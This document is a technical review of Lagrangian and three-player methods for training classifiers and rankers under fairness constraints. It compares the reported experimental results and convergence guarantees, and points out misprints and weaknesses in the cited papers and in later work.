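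Convergence is slower with constraints. The user picks a number ω between 0 and 0.5, and the constraint violation shrinks as $1/T^{\omega}$ while the excess loss shrinks as $1/T^{1/2-\omega}$. At ω = 1/4 both shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting the error bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at the faster rate without constraints. The slowdown arises because the proof requires the cap on the multipliers to grow with *T*. A higher cap enforces the constraints more strictly but loosens the bound on the loss. As in the two-player method, the bound on the violation applies to the true rates, but the loss is compared only with that of models that satisfy the surrogate constraints. If the surrogates are so strict that no model satisfies them, the theorem gives no guarantee.

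Several assumptions limit where these results apply:

- The goal or constraint must be convex in the rates, which includes the G-mean and KL-divergence but not a difference between two precisions.
- The surrogates must be convex in the model's parameters. That is true of a linear model with hinges and generally false for a neural network.
- The slope of the formula must have an upper limit. The G-mean and KL-divergence meet this condition only if the rates stay some distance above zero, because their slopes grow without limit as a rate approaches zero.
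- The comparison leaves out any model whose surrogate rates fall outside the range where the formula makes sense. Algorithm 2 can train such a model, but the theorem doesn't promise to match it.

### Differences between ratios

Convexity matters because the result is a mixture of models. A mixture's true positive rate is the average of its models' true positive rates, but its precision is generally not the average of their precisions. Suppose one model accepts 90 applicants, 81 of them qualified, and another accepts 10, one of them qualified. Their precisions are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5, but an even mixture has a precision of 82/100 = 0.82. If the first model accepted 10 applicants and the second 90, with the same precisions, the mixture's precision would be 0.18. "Shrinking", the procedure that reduces the number of models in the mixture, uses averages of the models' individual constraint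 values. For convex constraints, such an average never understates how far the mixture violates the constraint, but for ratios it can be too high or too low.

An earlier method by Celis and three co-authors can handle constraints on sums of ratios by solving many problems with linear constraints. Narasimhan and colleagues object that the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of rates. They instead offer heuristics, which are not guaranteed to find a good solution.

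Algorithm 3 gives each numerator and each denominator its own slack variable. Take the requirement that group A's precision may exceed group B's by at most 0.05. Since 1 minus precision is the share of accepted applicants who are unqualified, one can write this as a sum of two ratios:

(A's true positives / A's acceptances) + (B's false positives / B's acceptances) ≤ 1.05.

For the classifier in the example, the sum is 0.400/0.450 + 0.075/0.225 = 1.22. The slack variable for each numerator must be at least as large as the real numerator, and the one for each denominator at most as large as the real denominator. The program then applies the limit of 1.05 to the sum of the ratios of slack variables, and takes gradient steps on all the variables, including the slack variables. A ratio isn't convex in its two parts, so even the best multipliers may not lead to the best model. The method also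 assumes that the numerators and denominators stay above some positive number, which fails if a model accepts nobody in a group, because its precision for that group is then undefined.

The same algorithm can train a model to maximize the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision over many thresholds. Averaging the precision at a few fixed levels of recall, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, approximates this area, and the average is a sum of ratios.

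Algorithm 4 appears only in the preprint. It adapts a device that Pan and co-authors had used for the F-measure, and removes the division altogether. For 0 < *a* ≤ *b* < 1,

$$\frac{a}{b} = \min_u \left\{u^2 b - 2u\sqrt{b-a} + 1\right\}.$$

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the best *u* is √0.2/0.5 ≈ 0.894. The expression is then 0.4 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.6, which equals 0.3/0.5. The expression is convex in *b* and in a slack variable that stands in for *b* − *a* when *u* is fixed, and it is convex in *u* when those two are fixed. The program can therefore set the slack variable by formula again and take gradient steps on *u*, the model and the multipliers.

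When Narasimhan and colleagues insert the rates into this identity, they put the numerator where *b* should be. In the example, that would give 1 − 0.2/0.3 = 0.33 instead of 0.6. This looks like a misprint, but the proceedings version doesn't correct it because it omits Algorithm 4. An implementation based on the preprint needs the denominator in that position.

### Two players or three?

One reviewer of the NeurIPS submission by Narasimhan and colleagues found the term "three player" a little misleading. The model and slack players both minimize the Lagrangian, and they can do so separately only because it splits into two parts, so the reviewer would have counted them as one player. Narasimhan and colleagues concede in the published paper that the game is equivalent to one with two players, but they defend the three-player description as a useful way to think about the algorithms, because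 each of the three sets of variables can have its own update rule.

The reviewer also questioned whether the three-player paper had answered an open question, as Narasimhan and colleagues claim. Cotter and colleagues had proved convergence only when the multiplier player keeps its swap regret low, and left open whether the simpler version, with ordinary gradient steps for both players, also converges. The reviewer thought the three-player paper had instead proposed a different approach to the same problem, but admitted some confusion about how the two papers were related. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that they had addressed this confusion "pretty well" and still voted to accept. Another reviewer credited the paper with resolving open questions, though at a slightly worse convergence rate, and the meta-reviewer wrote that it was "very well received".

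The claim seems fair because the theorem covers a generalization of the algorithm that Cotter and colleagues had left without a proof. The older proof isn't obsolete, since the swap-regret version converges faster and, according to the three-player paper, can also be adapted to non-linear goals.

### Later work on ratios

For a single ratio, there is a more direct route. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, turn the ratio into a fixed cost for each kind of prediction. Take 1 minus the F-measure, which is (FP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN), and suppose that the lowest value any available model can reach is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 times the denominator from the numerator gives

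0.8 FP + 0.8 FN − 0.4 TP.

This weighted sum of rates is zero for the best model and positive for every model with a higher ratio, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing the ratio. Nobody knows the value 0.2 in advance, so the training procedure has to find it as well.

Earlier methods for such metrics usually estimated each example's probability of being positive and then looked for the best threshold. Mao and colleagues argue that this can fail when the family of models is limited. In their two-dimensional example, the best line for the F-measure has a different slope from the line that standard training finds, and changing the threshold can't correct this because it shifts the line without rotating it.

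Mao and colleagues' theory also addresses a weakness in the guarantee for Algorithm 2, which compares the result only with the best surrogate value. They design surrogates with "H-consistency bounds", where H is the family of models in use. These bounds limit how far a model's true cost can be from the best in the family, given how far its surrogate cost is from the best surrogate cost. The bounds include an extra term that can be above zero when the family is limited, so even perfect training on the surrogate may not find the best model.

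None of this applies directly to predictive parity, because the metrics that Mao and colleagues study are single ratios of weighted sums, while a difference in precision between two groups is a difference of two ratios with different denominators.

Mohri and Zhong (2026) come closer to that case in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Multi-Label Learning*. They study models that assign several labels to each item, such as tags to an image. One of their metrics, the macro average, averages a ratio calculated for each label, so it is a sum of ratios. They assume that the scoring function for each label can be trained independently, which splits the problem into one ratio per label. This split isn't possible when two groups share a model, because any change to the model can affect both precisions. Even if each group had its own model, a limit on the gap between their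 precisions would link the two models, since the precision allowed for one would depend on the precision of the other.

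## Did the trained models meet their fairness goals, and at what cost?

Training with a fairness goal made the groups more equal on most datasets in the two papers. The loss in accuracy ranged from none to large. On new data, the remaining gap between groups was often several times the limit set in training.

### Ranking and regression

In the pairwise paper, Narasimhan and colleagues tested five ranking problems and two regression problems:

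| Problem | Data | Task | Groups or attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 5,000 queries with 11 candidates each | Rank the one right answer first | A majority and a 10% minority |
| Business | 17,069 pairs of businesses | Rank the better match for a query higher | Chains and non-chains |
| Wiki | 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages | Rank toxic comments above others | Comments with and without the word "gay" |
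| W3C | 48 topics with 200 candidates each | Rank experts above non-experts | Women and men |
| Crime | 1,994 US communities | Rank the 30% with the most crime above the rest | Black share of the population |
| Law school | 27,234 students | Predict undergraduate grades | Women and men |
| Crime rate | The same communities | Predict crimes per person | Black share of the population |

Gupta and colleagues split each dataset at random, using half for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing. They trained the constrained models with a limit of 0.01 on the gap between two accuracies. These were marginal accuracies for Business, the two directional accuracies for the Black population share, and cross-group accuracies in all other cases.

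The comparison methods included Beutel and colleagues' fixed penalty, Kallus and Zhou's adjustment of scores after training, and reweighting the examples so that each group has the same balance of labels. In the table, the first number is the AUC for ranking (higher is better) or the squared error for regression (lower is better), and the number in brackets is the gap on test data.

| Problem | No constraint | Constrained | Robust | Beutel and colleagues | Kallus and Zhou | Reweighting |
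|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.86 (0.01) | 0.86 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.12) | 0.92 (0.28) |
| Business | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.66 (0.00) | 0.70 (0.06) |
| Wiki | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.96 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.02) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.97 (0.01) |
| W3C | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.54 (0.10) | 0.54 (0.14) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.65) | 0.54 (0.90) |
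| Crime | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.10) | – | – |
| Law school | 0.142 (0.30) | 0.143 (0.02) | – | 0.167 (0.06) | – | – |
| Crime rate | 0.021 (0.33) | 0.028 (0.03) | – | 0.033 (0.02) | – | – |

The law school result is the most favourable. Without a constraint, the model correctly ordered 79.5% of the pairs in which a woman had the higher grades, but only 49.0% of those in which a man did. With the constraint, these figures were 66.6% and 64.7%, and the accuracies within each gender barely changed. We would expect this if training mainly shifted one gender's predictions up or down, since such a shift doesn't change the order within each gender.

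The fairness constraints reduced accuracy more on the crime dataset. The constrained ranking model lost 0.12 of AUC, while robust optimization reached the same fairness gap and lost only 0.07. In predicting the crime rate, the constraint raised the squared error by a third.

Beutel and colleagues' method did better than constrained training on both measures for W3C. On Business and Crime, it was more accurate but had larger gaps. When predicting the crime rate, it had a slightly smaller gap but a larger error. Constrained training did better on both measures for the simulated and law school data, and on Wiki it had a higher AUC with a similar gap.

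The W3C figures, however, come from only 12 topics, a quarter of the 48, so differences of 0.01 between methods mean little, and an AUC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing. The constraint did clearly fix an extreme bias. The unconstrained model treated gender as a strong sign of expertise, ranking female experts above male non-experts 99.1% of the time but male experts above female non-experts only 2.8% of the time. Narasimhan and colleagues think the AUC rose slightly because the constraint reduced overfitting.

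On Wiki, reweighting did almost as well as the constraint, with a gap of 0.014 against 0.010 and a slightly higher AUC. This makes sense because 55% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9% of the others. Reweighting did not help on the simulated data, where both groups had the same balance of labels.

A fourth competing method, by Singh and Joachims, re-ranks each list to meet an exposure goal. It reduced the gap on the simulated data to 0.14, with an AUC of 0.88. On W3C, its requirements were impossible to meet for most topics, and a loosened version had an AUC of 0.37 and a gap of 0.85. These results are a weak test of the method because it aims at a different kind of fairness.

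### Levelling down

The Business result comes close to levelling down, which means making a model more equal mainly by making it worse for the better-served group. The constraint lowered accuracy for chains from 0.767 to 0.715 but raised it for non-chains only from 0.706 to 0.712. Robust optimization raised accuracy for both groups, to 0.804 for chains and 0.733 for non-chains. It served non-chains better than the constrained model did, even though its gap of 0.07 between the groups was larger than the gap without any constraint. Its overall AUC still fell, because it did worse on businesses in neither group.

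A second test on the simulated data shows a larger loss. This time Narasimhan and colleagues limited both the cross-group gap and the within-group gap to 0.01. Here are the accuracies on test data:

| Better candidate, worse candidate | No constraint | Constrained | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, majority | 0.941 | 0.743 | 0.881 |
| Majority, minority | 0.980 | 0.769 | 0.930 |
| Minority, majority | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.897 |
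| Minority, minority | 0.894 | 0.797 | 0.935 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Larger of the two gaps | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The robust model is more accurate than the constrained one for every kind of pair, and both have the same largest gap. Narasimhan and colleagues write that the constraint lowered all four accuracies, but in their figures one rose from 0.705 to 0.779.

The strict limit of 0.01 probably explains much of the constrained model's loss in performance. These models are linear with two features, so only the direction of the weights affects the ranking, and few directions can make both gaps nearly zero. Judging by the test figures, a limit of 0.06 would have allowed the robust model. The constrained model also failed to meet the 0.01 limit on new data.

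The pattern was similar with three simulated groups and a limit on the marginal gap. The constraint cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.03 but lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.72. Robust optimization had a gap of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.91.

### Matching acceptance rates

The experiments in the three-player paper differ between its two versions. In the preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues used six datasets, all with linear models:

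- COMPAS: who will reoffend, compared by gender.
- Crime: which communities have high crime, compared by whether their Black population share is above the median.
- Law: who will pass the bar exam, compared by race.
- Adult: who earns more than $50,000, compared by gender.
- Wiki: which comments are acceptable, compared by whether they contain "gay".
- Business: which pairs of descriptions refer to the same business, compared by whether it is a chain.

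They used four ninths of the examples for training, two ninths for tuning and a third for testing, except on Wiki, which came with its own split. The proceedings version leaves out Business.

The first task was to bring each group's acceptance rate close to the overall share of positive labels, measured by the sum of the two groups' KL-divergences. The model could make at most 10% more errors than a classifier trained only for accuracy. SPADE+ extends the earlier SPADE method to problems with constraints. COCO, an earlier method of Narasimhan's, uses estimated probabilities instead of surrogates. The simplest method compared sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group, without enforcing the error limit. The table shows the divergence on test data, with the error relative to the accuracy-only classifier in brackets.

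| Dataset | Accuracy only | Algorithm 2 | SPADE+ | COCO | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.115 | 0.000 (1.03) | 0.009 (1.03) | 0.043 (1.01) | 0.000 (1.01) |
| Crime (preprint) | 0.224 | 0.094 (1.11) | 0.158 (1.11) | 0.166 (0.90) | 0.005 (1.40) |
| Crime (proceedings) | 0.224 | 0.120 (1.11) | – | 0.252 (0.83) | 0.005 (1.40) |
| Law | 0.199 | 0.054 (1.12) | 0.040 (1.09) | 0.043 (1.05) | 0.001 (1.45) |
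| Adult | 0.114 | 0.014 (1.10) | 0.071 (1.03) | 0.011 (1.10) | 0.000 (1.22) |
| Wiki | 0.175 | 0.133 (1.09) | 0.083 (1.18) | 0.134 (1.17) | 0.001 (1.21) |
| Business | 0.014 | 0.007 (1.07) | 0.007 (1.03) | 0.004 (1.04) | 0.003 (1.05) |

Algorithm 2 did clearly better than SPADE+ and COCO on Crime, and on Wiki it was the only fairness method to stay within the error limit. SPADE+ and COCO both did better on Law, with lower divergence and fewer errors, and COCO did narrowly better on Adult and Business. Group thresholds were at least as good as every other method on COMPAS and Business while meeting the error limit, but they require knowing each person's group when making the decision.

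These results come from shrunken mixtures. In the preprint, Narasimhan and colleagues also tested choosing among all the saved models with equal probability, the version covered by Algorithm 2's guarantee. On Adult, this version had a divergence of 0.068, compared with 0.014 for the shrunken mixture. On Wiki, it made 30% more errors than the accuracy-only classifier, three times the allowed increase. Shrinking therefore accounts for a good part of the method's practical performance.

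### Matching F-measures

The second task was to maximize the overall F-measure while limiting how far the protected group's F-measure fell below everyone else's. This shortfall could be at most 0.01 in the preprint and 0.02 in the proceedings version. The table shows the overall F-measure on test data and, in brackets, the shortfall minus its limit. A negative number means that the shortfall was below the limit.

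| Dataset | Preprint: accuracy only | Preprint: Algorithm 3 | Preprint: Algorithm 4 | Proceedings: accuracy only | Proceedings: Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.652 (0.14) | 0.618 (0.04) | 0.629 (0.06) | 0.656 (0.13) | 0.627 (0.07) |
| Crime | 0.742 (0.07) | 0.735 (0.06) | 0.692 (0.12) | 0.742 (0.19) | 0.711 (0.11) |
| Law | 0.974 (0.08) | 0.927 (0.04) | 0.911 (0.01) | 0.973 (0.10) | 0.927 (0.04) |
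| Adult | 0.671 (0.05) | 0.655 (0.04) | 0.592 (0.02) | 0.675 (0.03) | 0.660 (0.04) |
| Wiki | 0.968 (0.19) | 0.838 (0.05) | 0.829 (0.02) | 0.968 (0.18) | 0.826 (0.00) |
| Business | 0.778 (0.04) | 0.764 (−0.04) | 0.762 (−0.04) | – | – |

In the preprint, only the Business models met the constraint on test data. Algorithm 4 usually reduced the violation more than Algorithm 3 did, but it also lowered F-measure more. On Crime, however, it increased the violation from 0.07 to 0.12.

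The results in the proceedings are somewhat better. Narasimhan and colleagues report that Algorithm 3 met the looser limit on Wiki and reduced the violation on Crime from 0.19 to 0.11. The best single model from training also met the looser limit on Law, but its F-measure was 0.842, compared with 0.973 for the accuracy-only classifier. On Adult, the constraint did not help on new data.

The Crime figures are a weak basis for comparing methods. The accuracy-only classifier has the same overall F-measure in both versions, but after adding back the allowance, the protected group's shortfall is 0.08 in one and 0.21 in the other.

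The preprint's formula for the violation also seems to have its sign reversed. It subtracts the other group's F-measure and 0.01 from the protected group's F-measure. If the protected group scored 0.60 and the other group 0.70, the constraint would fail by 0.09, but the formula gives −0.11. The reported figures make sense only if one swaps the two groups.

### Why models miss the limit on new data

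One reason is chance. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 qualified people in the test set, and the model's true positive rate is 0.80 for both. The standard error of the measured gap is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 0.018, so a measured gap above 0.01 would be common. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 12,800 qualified people in each group. The problem is easy to underestimate with pairs, because a hundred items in each group form 10,000 cross-group pairs, but one badly scored item affects 100 of them.

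The other reason is that training fits the model to the particular examples it sees, so a gap that training reduces is likely to be smaller on those examples than on new data. For F-measures on Adult, Algorithm 3's violation was 0.004 on the training data and 0.04 on the test data.

The main results tables in both papers give a single figure for each method and dataset, with no measure of variation across splits, so it is hard to say whether a difference such as 0.054 versus 0.043 on Law reflects the methods or chance.

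In a later comparison, *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025), Peng, Travadi and colleagues ran each method ten times on four datasets. The methods included the TensorFlow library that Narasimhan and colleagues used. The datasets were credit card records, medical images (Eyepacs and MURA) and text (ADE). One task was to maximize recall while keeping precision at or above 0.9, and another reversed the two measures.

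Peng and colleagues' own method gives every example an extra variable *s* that records whether the model accepts it. If the score is *a* and the threshold is *t*, they require

$$s + \max(0,\, s + a - 1 - t) - \max(0,\, s + a - t) = 0.$$

With a score of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, *s* = 1 satisfies the equation, since 1 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 0, and *s* = 0 does not. Unless the score equals the threshold, the equation is true only when *s* is 1 for an accepted example and 0 for a rejected one. The left side, unlike a count, has a slope that training can follow. In practice they loosen the equation to an inequality, which leaves the best solution unchanged, and increase the penalty for breaking it as training goes on.

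The table shows the average value of the constrained quantity in training and then on test data. The target is 0.9 throughout.

| Dataset | Precision: library | Precision: exact method | Recall: library | Recall: exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.005, 0.005 | 0.965, 0.837 | 0.936, 0.919 | 1.000, 0.668 |
| Eyepacs | 0.450, 0.493 | 0.901, 0.794 | 0.981, 0.983 | 0.920, 0.906 |
| ADE | 0.347, 0.348 | 0.900, 0.876 | 0.940, 0.936 | 0.903, 0.886 |
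| MURA | 0.074, 0.451 | 0.905, 0.944 | 0.693, 0.690 | 0.900, 0.753 |

In training, the library missed the precision target on all four datasets and met the recall target on three. The exact method met every target in training but only two of the eight on test data. The library did better on test recall, though sometimes with very low precision. On the credit card data, it had 91.9% recall and 1.3% precision, compared with 66.8% and 87.7% for the exact method.

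Peng and colleagues suspect that the library's trouble comes from Lagrangian training, which can't guarantee that a model will meet its constraints when the problem isn't convex. This is a serious concern for anyone using the library with a neural network. But Peng and colleagues took the best single model from each run, while the guarantees for the library's methods cover mixtures of models. They also didn't test gaps between groups.

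Gupta and colleagues suggest setting a stricter target in training or adjusting the threshold on a separate validation set. Neither remedy will necessarily help if the new data are distributed differently, as in MURA, where the balance of positive and negative cases changes between the training and test sets.

### Wrong group labels

All of these experiments treat group membership as known. In practice, people may hide their gender or race in a survey, and some datasets use labels predicted by another model. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, include the pairwise paper among the works that assume correct group labels, though they did not test its method.

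Wu and colleagues prove that a model's true gap can exceed the gap measured with noisy labels by at most the distance between the true and noisy distributions of pairs. If the noise leaves the proportions of the groups unchanged, this distance is at most the share of pairs containing a wrong label. With 5% of labels wrong at random, that share is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. In the worst case, a model with no measured gap could have a true gap of nearly 0.10, about ten times the limit in the pairwise experiments. Their method guards against this by training for the worst distribution of pairs within an estimated distance of the noisy one.

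The experiments by Wu and colleagues are less alarming than the theorem. The researchers write that wrong labels significantly increase the violation of an existing method, which maximizes the lowest group accuracy. But on the Adult data, that method's violation rises only from 0.0350 with 10% of the gender labels flipped to 0.0375 with 50% flipped. Over the same range, the violation of their own method falls from 0.0332 to 0.0316. These figures don't include clean labels, so the violations could have jumped between 0% and 10%.

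Flipping 50% of the gender labels at random leaves no information about gender in them, but the existing method still had less than half the 0.0766 violation of a model trained only for AUC. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than knowing who belongs to which group.

### Adjusting scores after training

A user who can't retrain a model can still change its scores. FairPOT, by Liu and colleagues, changes some of the disadvantaged group's scores and leaves the advantaged group's alone. It first finds the mapping from the disadvantaged group's score distribution to the advantaged group's that minimizes the average squared change in score. Because each score is a single number, this mapping matches scores by rank, so the disadvantaged group's median would move to the other group's median. FairPOT then applies the mapping only to the top share λ of the disadvantaged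 group's scores. For new people, it interpolates between the nearest training scores.

Liu and colleagues start with the highest scores because these are the most likely to belong to people with positive labels, whom an unfair model ranks too low. Moving every score would make the two distributions nearly identical, but it could lift people with negative labels above people in the other group with positive ones. The team therefore tries many values of λ, discards any result that is worse than another on both AUC and the cross-group gap, and lets the user choose among the rest.

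Liu and colleagues tested FairPOT on simulated data, bank marketing data, COMPAS and 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. They report that it consistently did better than other ways of adjusting scores, including Kallus and Zhou's, often with only a slight loss of AUC and sometimes a gain. They didn't compare it with methods that build fairness into training, so the results don't show whether FairPOT would beat the constrained models in the pairwise paper. Using FairPOT also requires knowing each new person's group, and they define it for only two groups, so it can't directly replace the constraints on continuous attributes.
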